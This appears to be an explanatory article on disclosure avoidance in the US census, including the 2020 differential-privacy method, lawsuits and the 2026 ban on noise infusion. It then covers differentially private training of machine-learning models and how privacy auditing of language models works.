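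They had a good point about equal populations. Swapping had left block totals unchanged, whereas TopDown altered almost all of them. Two congressional districts with exactly equal published populations may differ by dozens of people in the Bureau's confidential count. But that count has errors too. The Bureau estimates that the 2020 census missed about 5% of Hispanic residents, which matters much more for representation than a difference of a few dozen people in a district of roughly 760,000.

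Kenny and colleagues had also used test data with an ε of 10.3 for the tables about people. After hearing from users, the Bureau raised ε to 17.14 and adjusted the settings to reduce the bias. In *Census TopDown* (2021), Cohen, Duchin and colleagues were more reassuring, even about the earlier versions. They worked with reconstructed data for Texas and found that map-makers could still balance district populations tolerably well and detect racially polarised voting, which courts look for in voting rights cases.

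The Bureau later released the noisy figures from before the adjustment, as many statisticians had asked, so that researchers could account for the noise and avoid the bias. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* that these figures were too noisy to use unless the analyst modelled the noise explicitly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial groups. The adjustment that causes the bias also removes much of the noise, because it combines information from all six levels. After the adjustment, TopDown was about as accurate as swapping had been. The errors of both methods were generally no larger than other errors in the census, but could be substantial in places with few people.

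Earlier census tables were less accurate than they looked, and critics who said that differential privacy had ruined the census were comparing the 2020 results with those tables. Even so, a village council that received an impossible age distribution in 2020 had a legitimate complaint. The Bureau advised users to combine blocks before drawing conclusions, but this does not help people whose whole community is one block.

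### The 2020 methods in court

Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy. A three-judge federal court refused to block the method that June, before the Bureau had published the redistricting data.

A second case began in Florida in September 2025. The plaintiffs were Republican congressman Byron Donalds, two political groups and some of their officers. They challenged both differential privacy and imputation, the practice of estimating how many people live at an address when nobody answers and other records don't establish the number. A three-judge court entered judgment on July 7, 2026, and the plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court three days later, in case No. 26-205.

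The appeal is about imputation. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, filed in October 2026, the Department of Justice asks the Supreme Court to uphold the judgment on the grounds that the plaintiffs lack standing (a personal injury that a court could remedy) and that their 2025 lawsuit came too late. The Court could accept either argument without considering whether noise is lawful. The department also points out that in 2002 the Court approved the limited use of imputation.

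Anyone worried about seats in Congress has more reason to object to imputation than to the noise, because imputation changes state population totals and the Bureau added no noise to them.

### The order of June 2026

Opponents of noise got from the executive what they had not got from the courts. On June 4, 2026 the Secretary of Commerce issued Department Administrative Order 216-26, which covers everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) sorts methods of protection into three categories:

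- **Coarsening** reduces detail, for example by rounding, grouping or giving ranges. It is the preferred method for every product.
- **Suppression** withholds certain values. Agencies may use it only as a last resort, when the law rules out coarsening or when coarsening would badly damage a product's accuracy or usefulness.
- **Noise infusion** modifies a dataset by adding random values to certain entries. The order bans it for all statistical products.

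The order's stated primary goal is accurate and objective information. It also says that it does not override any statute, so Title 13 still applies in full.

The Census Bureau reads the ban broadly. Its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, published in August, defines noise infusion to include swapping records and replacing real records with synthetic ones. The order therefore rules out the main protection used in every census since 1990, so it does not restore the 2010 system as some critics of differential privacy might have hoped.

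Supporters say people should get the numbers the government collected. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, told statisticians in August that the order was meant as a "fairly blunt statement" that the Bureau will publish more or less what it collects. Officials also argue, according to Hart (2026) in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, that users can see when a figure is missing or rounded and take that into account, but that noise is harder to notice. Hart, who runs the non-profit Data Foundation, adds that Bureau staff had long presented ε as a technical setting when it was a policy choice about acceptable risk.

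Hart is right about ε, and an elected government has a fair claim to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy. The visibility argument is weaker, because the Bureau published the amount of noise in 2020 after keeping its swapping rate secret for decades. That disclosure is a large part of why people noticed the noise.

The Center for Renewing America, a policy group founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought, complained that differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asked about citizenship. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, which many other privacy researchers co-signed, replies that the law requires the Bureau to hide individuals' status.

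Dwork and the co-signers also accuse the department of bypassing legally required procedures. *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026), from the Census Project, a coalition of data users, describes such orders as internal directives that need no public comment period, though many people at a meeting on the order thought this process inadequate for so large a change. According to Brookings' *What’s the noise?*, Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked what technical evidence supported the order and whether the department had consulted experts.

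The order is unlikely to make small-area statistics more accurate. Suppose a rural county has 100 blocks with four people in each. Rounding every block to the nearest ten would give a county total of zero instead of 400. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each block's count would distort single blocks badly but put the total off by only about 30. The Association of Public Data Users, in *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), likewise says that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding. It adds that even critics of the 2020 methods have expressed deep concern about the ban.

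### Five totals that expose four firms

Coarsening can also fail to protect anyone. Dwork and the co-signers extend an example by the economist Nathan Goldschlag about County Business Patterns, the Bureau's yearly statistics on local employers. If a county has one brewery, the published number of brewery workers is that firm's headcount. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own staff from the total to get the other's. The obvious remedy is to merge categories until no total covers a single firm.

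In the extended version, the county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. The Bureau publishes only totals that cover two firms each. Suppose the true numbers of employees are as follows.

| | Brewery | Bottler | Town total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| South Bend | 30 | 8 | 38 |
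| County total | 42 | 13 | 55 |

The two town totals and the two industry totals are not enough to determine exactly how many workers each firm has. Adding one worker to the North Bend brewery and one to the South Bend bottler, and removing one from each of the other firms, leaves all four totals unchanged. But if every firm has at least one employee, only twelve combinations fit the totals, and the North Bend brewery has between 5 and 16 workers.

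A fifth total, for the two publicly owned firms, removes the remaining doubt. It is 12 + 8 = 20. Add it to the brewing total and subtract the total for South Bend:

42 + 20 − 38 = 24.

The South Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler cancel out, leaving the North Bend brewery counted twice. It has 12 workers, and subtracting from the other totals shows that the other three firms have 30, 5 and 8. A total for the two privately owned firms would work equally well, because subtracting it from 55 gives the total for the public ones.

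Every total complied with a rule against publishing figures for single firms. The Bureau could withhold the fifth total or round them all. If it rounded to the nearest ten, the same sum would give 40 + 20 − 40 = 20, and halving that gives an estimate of 10 workers at the brewery. Since each rounded figure can be off by up to 5, the true number could be anywhere from 3 to 17. Rounding therefore gives the brewery some protection, but it makes the figure for a firm of 5 useless.

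It is harder to know when the tables have been coarsened enough. To protect the four firms, somebody has to notice that the town, industry and ownership tables combine in this way, and check every future table against all of them. The Bureau publishes millions of figures, and coarsening has no measure of privacy loss like ε that can be added up across tables. Hart says the Bureau has yet to answer what method will replace this accounting.

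According to Hart, the Bureau still allows probabilistic rounding for some products despite the ban, but only after a special review and not for the 2030 census. The Bureau might, for example, round a count of 11 to 10 four times out of five and to 15 otherwise, which keeps the average correct. This method does not satisfy pure differential privacy, because a published 15 proves that the true count was not 10.

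### What the Bureau will publish now

Bureau leaders say they are not discontinuing any product because of the order. They will not revise tables already published, and they may keep using internal files that contain noise as long as they add no more noise. Researchers who use confidential data in the Bureau's secure centres can still protect their own papers with noise. The August guidance gives a different timetable for each product.

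| Product | Main change |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | The Bureau plans to release a demonstration product in mid-2027 for public comment |
| American Community Survey | Gradual change, complete by 2029 |
| Economic indicators | Mostly none, because suppression already protects them |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
| County Business Patterns | The Bureau is looking for an alternative to noise |
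| Employment data based on state unemployment insurance records | Noise continues until states revise the agreements that require it |

In 2025, a Census Bureau working group compared ten methods for protecting block populations in the 2030 census, including suppression, rounding and three kinds of swapping. It chose noise with a formal privacy guarantee, according to the Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*, but the Bureau has since marked that plan as out of date. Abowd and colleagues had also tested suppression on the 2010 data. The versions they tried gave only partial protection against reconstruction and destroyed the block figures that states need for redistricting.

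Michael Hawes, who chaired the August session with statisticians, told them, "There will be consequences. That's unavoidable." The Bureau has not relaxed its reading of Title 13 and still treats reconstruction that identifies people as unacceptable. It therefore has to give up detail, and it expects to do so mostly for small places and small population groups.

The first visible effect was on the American Community Survey, a continuous survey that provides most local figures on income, education, housing and health insurance. The survey had never used differential privacy for its main tables, but it relied on swapping and on synthetic values for some sensitive answers, and the broad reading of the ban covers both. Its one-year estimates usually come out in September. On August 4, in a schedule for its autumn releases, the Census Bureau (2026) left the date for the 2025 estimates open while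 it looked for methods that complied with the order. A month later, The Census Project (2026) sent a letter of protest to Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. Its signatories included the American Statistical Association, the National Association of Home Builders and the National Restaurant Association.

The Bureau released the one-year estimates on October 29. They were the survey's first under the new policy (CTData, *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, 2026). The main one-year tables cover only places with at least 65,000 people, and a supplementary set covers those with at least 20,000. Smaller towns and neighbourhoods depend on the five-year estimates, which combine five years of answers and carry a greater risk of exposing someone. On December 4, the Bureau said it was working toward releasing the 2021–2025 estimates in January 2027.

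## Training a model under differential privacy

A hospital that trains a model on patient records can treat the training set as the dataset, the training program as the mechanism and the finished parameters as the published result. Differential privacy then limits how much one patient's record can change the probability of any set of possible parameters. Ordinary training uses random numbers to set the starting parameters and choose the batches, but this randomness doesn't guarantee such a limit.

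Everything a model does after training is computed from its parameters, so the post-processing property extends the guarantee to every answer it gives, however many questions users ask, as well as to compressed copies and further training on other data. The guarantee holds even against someone who can inspect the parameters. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) wanted this protection for models stored on phones, and they allowed for an attacker who controls every training example except the one being protected. By contrast, a filter that stops a chatbot from repeating patients' names is useless once somebody copies the parameters. The post-processing property does not cover a chatbot that looks up patients' records while answering, because that uses the confidential data again.

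### Why noise on the finished parameters is not enough

*What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) showed that privacy rarely makes learning impossible in principle. A data holder with unlimited computing time can score every candidate rule by how many training examples it classifies correctly, then pick one with the exponential mechanism. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

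In the same year, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Claire Monteleoni developed a practical method for logistic regression. The survey *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) dates the field to their work. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009), which they wrote with Anand Sarwate, compares adding noise to the finished parameters with adding a random linear term to the loss before minimizing it.

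Adding noise to the trained parameters works for logistic regression because the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). With a penalty of strength Λ on large parameters, and inputs scaled to a length of at most 1, replacing one of n examples moves the minimum by at most 2/(nΛ). For 10,000 patients and Λ = 0.01, the minimum moves by at most 0.02, and the data holder can set the noise accordingly.

The loss of a deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of parameters, has many local minima instead of one. Removing a single record could lead training to a different minimum, and nobody has a useful limit on how far the final parameters could move. The data holder would have to add enough noise for the worst case, as with the median of incomes, and Abadi and colleagues point out that this much noise would make the model useless.

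### One step of DP-SGD

The alternative is to add noise during training. Each step uses the data only to compute a sum of gradients, and the program can limit how much one example contributes to a sum. Researchers proposed methods of this kind in 2013 and 2014, and Abadi and colleagues adapted them to deep networks. The result, differentially private stochastic gradient descent or DP-SGD, is now the standard method, and Google used it to train its language model VaultGemma. Each step has seven parts:

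1. Form a batch by including each of the N training examples independently with probability q = L/N, where L is the intended batch size.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than C to length C, keeping its direction. This is called clipping.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the sum.
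6. Divide by L.
7. Multiply by a small number η, the learning rate, and subtract the result from the parameters.

If θ stands for the parameters and gᵢ for the gradient of example i, the whole step is

new θ = θ − (η/L) × (Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise),

where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of the gradient. Suppose a model has only two parameters, currently 2 and 1, and a batch contains three examples, one of them an outlier. Let C = 1, σ = 1, L = 3 and η = 0.1.

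| | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| Example 2 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Example 3 | (−6, 8) | 10 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Sum | (−5.1, 8.4) | | (0.3, 1.2) |

If the noise is (0.9, −0.6), the noisy sum is (1.2, 0.6) and the average is (0.4, 0.2). The parameters change from (2, 1) to (1.96, 0.98). Removing the third example would change the unclipped sum by a distance of 10 but the clipped sum by only 1, which noise with a standard deviation of 1 can partly hide. The program divides by 3 even if the batch is larger or smaller, because the actual size depends on who is in the data.

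Clipping can change the direction of a step as well as limit its size. Without clipping or noise, this step would have increased the first parameter, because the outlier outweighed the other two examples, but clipping alone would have made the parameter decrease. The outlier may be a typing error, but it may also be the record of a patient with a rare disease, from which the model could have learned a lot.

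A larger clipping threshold C distorts the gradients less but requires more noise. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) note in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* that a wide range of small values of C works about equally well if the learning rate changes to match. This suggests that the noise does more harm than the distortion.

Ordinary training programs often clip gradients too, to keep training stable, but they clip the batch's average gradient. That would not be enough here, because removing one example could reverse the clipped average, changing it by up to 2C. DP-SGD limits the change in the average to C/L by clipping each example's gradient.

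DP-SGD also rules out batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each example's values using averages over the batch. Each example would affect the gradients of all the others, so clipping its own gradient would not limit its influence. De and colleagues instead used group normalisation, which rescales values within a single image. In their tests, this raised accuracy from 50.8% without normalisation to 66.3%.

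### Random batches and the total privacy loss

Choosing batches at random strengthens the guarantee, because most steps don't use any given person's data. Suppose a step has a guarantee of ε₀ for the examples in its batch, and Ann's record enters the batch with probability q. With probability 1 − q the step doesn't use her record, so every result is exactly as likely as it would be without her. With probability q it does use her record, and a result can be up to e^ε₀ times as likely. Overall, her presence raises the probability of a result by a factor of at most

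1 − q + q·e^ε₀ = 1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1).

Suppose a training step with ε₀ = 1 runs on a random batch drawn at sampling rate q = 0.01. Apart from δ, one record can then change the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 1.017, so the step's ε is about 0.017. Sampling also multiplies any δ by q. These reductions depend on keeping the membership of each batch secret.

Training can take thousands of steps, and their privacy losses add up. Abadi and colleagues consider a run of 10,000 steps with sampling ratio q = 0.01, noise level σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Advanced composition gives a total ε of 9.34 for this run, while their moments accountant gives 1.26 because it takes the specific noise distribution into account.

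For a chosen number λ, the moments accountant computes a figure for one step called a moment:

ln(average of e^(λ × privacy loss)).

The moments of successive steps add up. Large privacy losses dominate this kind of average, so a small total means that large losses are rare. More precisely, the probability that the total loss exceeds ε is at most e^(total moment − λε). Setting this equal to δ gives

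ε = (total moment + ln(1/δ))/λ.

In the example, with λ = 19, one step has a moment of about 0.00124, so 10,000 steps have a total of 12.4. Since ln(1/δ) is 11.5, ε is (12.4 + 11.5)/19, or 1.26. The program tries many values of λ and keeps the lowest ε. With four times as many steps, ε only doubles, to 2.55.

Ilya Mironov restated the same idea in 2017 using Rényi divergence, an existing measure of how much two distributions differ. The Rényi divergence of order λ + 1 is the moment divided by λ, which is 0.65 for the run above. Converting it to an ε adds 11.5/19, or 0.61.

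A newer method keeps the whole privacy loss distribution, the probability of each possible loss, and combines these distributions numerically, step by step. For one run with σ = 0.5, *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* puts ε below 3.43 with Rényi accounting and below 1.96 with privacy loss distributions. The model and its protection are the same in both cases, so a better accountant can make an old training method look like an improvement. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, therefore ask researchers to say which accountant they used.

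All these methods assume that the attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step, although a hospital normally publishes only the final model. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that withholding the gradients does not in general give a lower ε, though it can for bowl-shaped losses.

### Shuffled batches

The calculation of ε assumes Poisson sampling, in which each example enters each batch independently. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset and works through it in equal-sized batches. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that they shuffled in practice and assumed Poisson sampling "for ease of analysis". *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) describes the same mismatch in leading implementations, and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large implementations still favour shuffling.

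*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* uses an extreme case to show the danger. Suppose Ann's record adds 1 to the sum for its batch and every other record adds −1. With shuffled batches of 100, the batch containing Ann's record has a sum of −98, and all the others have a sum of −100. If her record is blank, the highest sum is −99. An attacker can look for the batch with the highest sum and check how far it is above the others. With Poisson sampling, batch sizes vary by about ten in either direction, so the sums vary whatever Ann's record contains. Training also has a 37% chance of never using her record in as many steps as one full pass would take.

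For 10,000 steps in a single pass, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Shuffling the records gives almost the same ε as using them in a fixed order. A developer who shuffles but reports 1.96 claims that probabilities change by at most a factor of about 7, when the worst case is a factor of more than 59,000. At σ = 1.3 both values are much smaller, but the gap remains, with ε below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

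Real gradients rarely look like Ann's, and a model trained with shuffling may leak much less than these figures allow. But ε bounds the worst-case leakage, so a developer can't justify a value that is too low by pointing to typical cases.

The remedy is fairly practical. Chua and colleagues built a version of Poisson sampling for datasets too large to fit in memory. Many computers work in parallel to choose which batches each example will join. They then pad small batches with blank examples and trim the rare oversized ones, which increases δ slightly. The researchers trained models to predict clicks on advertisements, using about 46 million examples. At the same noise level, the models were about as accurate as with shuffling. When the researchers instead added enough noise for shuffled training to meet the stated ε, Poisson sampling was more accurate at small values of ε. At large values,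 shuffling needed less noise and was slightly more accurate.

### Two methods that do not need random batches

A company that trains a model on users' phones can't choose a truly random batch, because phones take part only when they are available. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) designed DP-FTRL for this situation in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*. FTRL stands for "follow the regularized leader", a training method that sets the parameters from the running total of all gradients so far. Over eight steps, DP-FTRL adds noise to each step's gradient, to the sum of each consecutive pair, to the sum of each half and to the total. The sum of the first seven gradients can then be calculated by adding the first half, the next pair and the seventh step, so it includes three amounts of noise instead of seven. In a single pass over the data, each example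 affects only four of these noisy values.

DP-FTRL beat DP-SGD at every privacy level when random sampling could not be assumed, but only at moderate to large values of ε when it could. Kairouz and colleagues later corrected their first published version, which had understated the effect of using the same example in several passes. For long training runs, the correction raised the ε at which DP-FTRL overtakes DP-SGD.

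Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) adds noise to the votes that label a model's training data, rather than to the training itself. In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), Papernot, Abadi and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits among 250 "teacher" models, so that each image could affect only one teacher. The teachers voted on the labels for 100 new images, with Laplace noise added to the vote counts. A "student" model learned from these labels and from other, unlabelled images, and only the student is published. It classified 98% of digits correctly, with ε = 2.04.

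That ε depends on how strongly the teachers agreed, which in turn depends on the private data. Papernot and colleagues say that a safe release would add noise to the figure, but they report it without noise. An analysis that ignores the agreement gives an ε of 5.80. PATE also needs enough data to train hundreds of teachers, as well as similar images that aren't sensitive, which a hospital studying a rare disease may not have.

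### How accurate the models are

Abadi and colleagues tested DP-SGD on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Their network recognised 98.3% of the test digits without privacy. With δ = 10⁻⁵, it recognised 90% at ε = 0.5, 95% at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they got 67% at ε = 2, 70% at ε = 4 and 73% at ε = 8, compared with about 80% for the same set-up without privacy.

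These were good results for 2016, but later ones are much better. The table gives accuracies at ε = 8. Pretraining means the model first learned from other images without privacy protection. ImageNet has 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes, and JFT-4B is an internal Google collection of four billion labelled images.

| Private dataset | Source | Pretraining data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
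| CIFAR-10 | Abadi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | De and colleagues | none | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | De and colleagues | ImageNet | 96.7% |
| ImageNet | De and colleagues | none | 32.4% |
| ImageNet | De and colleagues | JFT-4B | 86.7% |

*DP-MicroAdam* (2025) gives 39.2% as the best accuracy at ε = 8 for training on ImageNet alone. Pretraining has raised accuracy far more than any improvement to DP-SGD. The model pretrained on JFT-4B reached 88.5% without differential privacy, and training it at ε = 8 lowered its accuracy by less than two percentage points. However, the privacy guarantee does not cover the people in the four billion pretraining images.

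Pretraining helps most when the public and private images look alike. Mokhtari and colleagues used EyePACS, a set of retinal scans graded for diabetic eye disease. A large model trained on web images had an AUC of 50.7% before seeing any of the scans, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and a perfect model scores 100%.

A smaller model was pretrained on ImageNet, and all its parameters were then trained privately on the scans. It scored 80.8% at ε = 8 and 69.3% at ε = 1. Without privacy it scored 83.6%, and the best published model scored 95.1%, so noise accounts for only a small part of the shortfall at ε = 8. Several techniques that helped De and colleagues on CIFAR-10 made little difference on these scans or worsened the results.

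*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, compared with 56.4% for DP-SGD. Its method protects the images but not their labels. This hardly matters for photographs of cats, but with medical scans it could expose patients' diagnoses.

### Large batches and the cost of separate gradients

Part of the improvement since 2016 came from larger batches. In the worked example, the noise was about as large as the sum it was added to. With 3,000 examples in the same proportions, the clipped sum would be (300, 1,200), and the same noise would barely matter. But a larger batch increases q, which raises the privacy loss of each step. To keep the same ε, the developer has to increase σ or take fewer steps.

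The main part of each step's moment is proportional to

q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1).

When σ is well above 1, this is close to q²/σ². Doubling both the batch size and σ then leaves the privacy loss and the noise in the average almost unchanged. When σ is small, the exponential grows very quickly as σ falls. By this formula, a developer who starts at σ = 1 and halves the batch size can lower σ only to about 0.70 for the same privacy loss, which leaves 39% more noise in the average. Small batches therefore give noisier averages at the same level of privacy. Large batches also even out the ordinary differences between examples, without increasing the privacy loss.

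De and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.3% to 70.0% at ε = 8 by increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096. They got their best result with a batch size of 16,384, about a third of the dataset. Abadi and colleagues had recommended roughly the square root of the number of examples, which is 224 for CIFAR-10. Beyond a certain size, larger batches require more passes over the data, so the added accuracy takes more computing time.

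Storing a separate gradient for each example takes a lot of memory. Ordinary training doesn't need separate gradients, because it can compute the summed gradient for a batch directly. The largest layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, have 8,192 × 2,048 parameters, or about 17 million. At four bytes per number, one example's gradient for one of these layers takes 67 megabytes, and the gradients for a batch of 1,000 examples take 67 gigabytes.

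Clipping requires only the length of each example's gradient. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow showed how to compute this length for simple layers without computing the gradient itself. Fast gradient clipping, a method from 2021, first finds the lengths and then multiplies each example's loss by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). An ordinary backward pass with these adjusted losses produces the sum of the clipped gradients.

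Ghost clipping, from the same year, extends Goodfellow's shortcut to text by comparing every token in an example with every other. For a text of T tokens, it stores about 2T² numbers per layer. This saves a lot of memory for short texts, but at 4,096 tokens it comes to 34 million numbers, twice as many as the gradient of Llama's largest layer. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) notes that these methods also usually assume the squared gradient lengths for different groups of parameters can be added up, which isn't true when a model uses the same parameters in two places.

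Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, estimate the length instead of calculating it exactly. They multiply one of the two tables of numbers that make up a layer's gradient by a random table with 32 columns. On average, the squared length of the much smaller result equals the true squared length. Memory use grows in proportion to T instead of T².

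If an estimate is too low, the program doesn't shorten the gradient enough, and the example has more influence than C allows. Ullah and colleagues work out how likely such errors are and include them in the privacy calculation. At ε = 0.7, this raises σ by about 7%, from 4.07 to 4.35.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B (trained the existing model further) on texts of 4,096 tokens. Peak memory, measured for one layer at a time, fell by 15% to 40%. At ε = 2, the model trained with the new method answered 61.31% of a set of questions exactly right, compared with 61.35% for standard DP-SGD and 61.06% without privacy. At the stronger privacy setting of ε = 0.7, all the private methods, including the new one, classified news articles with 64% to 71% accuracy, down from about 95% without privacy.

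### What the reported ε leaves out

Before the final run, developers usually try many combinations of hyperparameters, such as learning rate, batch size, σ and C. If they try twenty settings on the same private data, each with ε = 8, and publish the best model, adding the values gives a total ε of 160. The actual privacy loss is lower because only one model is published, and Abadi and colleagues cite a theorem that gives a tighter limit. De and colleagues state that their ε values leave out tuning. That is acceptable when comparing methods on public photographs, but a hospital would have to include tuning in its ε or tune on data that isn't confidential.

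Other decisions can depend on the private data. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients, but computing that median uses the records. Choosing when to stop training by watching the results causes a similar problem, so they fixed the number of steps and the privacy parameters in advance. Some networks need the average brightness of the training images, and Mokhtari and colleagues add noise to that average. If the hospital also publishes the model's exact accuracy on a separate group of its patients, the training ε does not cover those patients.

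The unit of privacy in DP-SGD is whatever the program treats as one example. CheXpert, another dataset that Mokhtari and colleagues use, contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients. If every X-ray is a separate example, the reported ε covers single X-rays, not patients. Combining each patient's X-rays into one example before clipping makes the ε cover patients, because clipping then sets the same limit on each patient's influence on a training step, however many X-rays they have.

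## Privately trained language models: performance and leakage

The ε that a developer reports for a language model is an upper limit on leakage, proved from the training procedure. To find out how much a model leaks in practice, researchers attack it. They can also use attacks to test ordinary models, which have no finite ε, and attacks can reveal that a supposedly private training program does not do what its proof assumes.

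### Extraction and membership inference

An extraction attack tests memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce specific training text. In the usual version, the tester takes 100 consecutive tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50. Google's researchers call a passage exactly memorised if every token matches, and approximately memorised if the continuation differs by no more than 10%, or about five insertions, deletions or substitutions.

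A correct continuation doesn't prove memorisation, because a model can complete predictable text, such as a list of the months, without having memorised the passage. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) correct for this by testing similar passages that weren't in the training data and subtracting the number the model completes. The result also depends on how the model picks its tokens. With greedy decoding it always outputs the most probable token, so the attacker gets the same continuation every time. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, the attacker can repeat the prompt until the right text appears.

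Membership inference is an easier attack. The attacker already has the whole text, such as a patient's letter, and only guesses whether it was in the training data. The evidence is usually the loss, which tends to be lower for text that the model has trained on. Mitchell and colleagues give each text the score

ln(probability under the trained model) − ln(probability under the model before training).

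The second term corrects for text that is easy to predict anyway. The attacker guesses "member" when the score is above a threshold. Auditors call the attacker's detection rate the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-alarm rate the false-positive rate (FPR).

If an attacker cannot tell whether a text was in a model's training data, they cannot extract it from the model either. But an attacker may be able to tell that a model was trained on a letter without being able to extract any of its words.

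### Turning an attack into a limit on ε

In an audit, the tester plants known examples, called canaries, in the training data and then attacks the model to detect them. Rearranging the limit that differential privacy sets on the attacker's detection rate gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

So a successful attack proves that ε is at least a certain size, whatever the developer says.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues checked the privacy of a new training method called backpropagation clipping. Its developers had reported 98.9% accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, whereas Abadi and colleagues had needed ε = 8 to reach 97%.

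The canary was a digit with the wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner. Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without it, and guessed that a model had been trained on the canary whenever its loss on the canary was below 2.64. They had chosen the canary and the threshold using other models, which they then discarded so that the choice couldn't bias the result.

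| | Guesses of "member" | Rate | Cautious rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the canary | 4,922 | 4.922% | at least 4.491% |
| Trained without it | 174 | 0.174% | at most 0.274% |

The measured rates give an ε of 3.34. But measured rates depend partly on luck, and an attack with one correct guess and no false alarms would "prove" that ε is infinite. An auditor therefore uses confidence limits, which are the cautious rates in the table. They give

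ln((0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274) = ln 16.4,

which is just over 2.79. The chance that the cautious rates are wrong is below one in ten billion. If ε had really been 0.21, a false-positive rate of 0.274% would have allowed a true-positive rate of at most 0.34%.

The program averaged the loss over each batch, so every example's gradient was already divided by the batch size when the program clipped it. The developers divided by the batch size again when they set the noise, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. They accepted the finding and increased the noise, but the correct amount made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes, and they recommend routine audits. They calculate that training 1,000 models, about eight hours' work on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute this claim with 99% confidence.

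The formula has to allow for the worst possible kind of noise. An auditor who assumes Gaussian noise can get a higher limit from the same attack. Let μ be the number of standard deviations by which one record shifts the result, which was 1.67 for the count with noise of standard deviation 0.6. Then

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. *SnapAudit* (2025) explains how to convert μ back into ε. For the MNIST audit, the cautious rates give −1.70 and −2.78, so μ is at least 1.08. This corresponds to an ε of about 4.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

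*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) audits a program with a common bug, clipping the batch's average gradient instead of each example's. The standard formula gave a lower bound on ε of less than 10, which might suggest that the model was private and its claimed ε only slightly too low. The method based on error curves proved that ε was above 35. The paper also warns that an audit would probably miss a biased way of choosing batches, and many programs choose batches differently from the way their privacy calculation assumes. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes a tool that inspects the software to find where a guarantee fails, which an attack on the finished model can't do.

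A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. *UniAud* (2025) reports that for models with a proven ε of 4, the best earlier audits showed that ε was at least about 1.3 when the auditor could see only the model's outputs, and at least 2.2 when the auditor could see its inner workings. The true leakage lies between those figures and 4. Stronger canaries narrow the gap. However, *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) found that in image models they helped less consistently at ε = 1, where the noise hides most of the signal.

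### Audits of language models

Auditors cannot train a large language model 200,000 times, so they plant thousands of canaries in a single training run and hold back thousands more as a control group.

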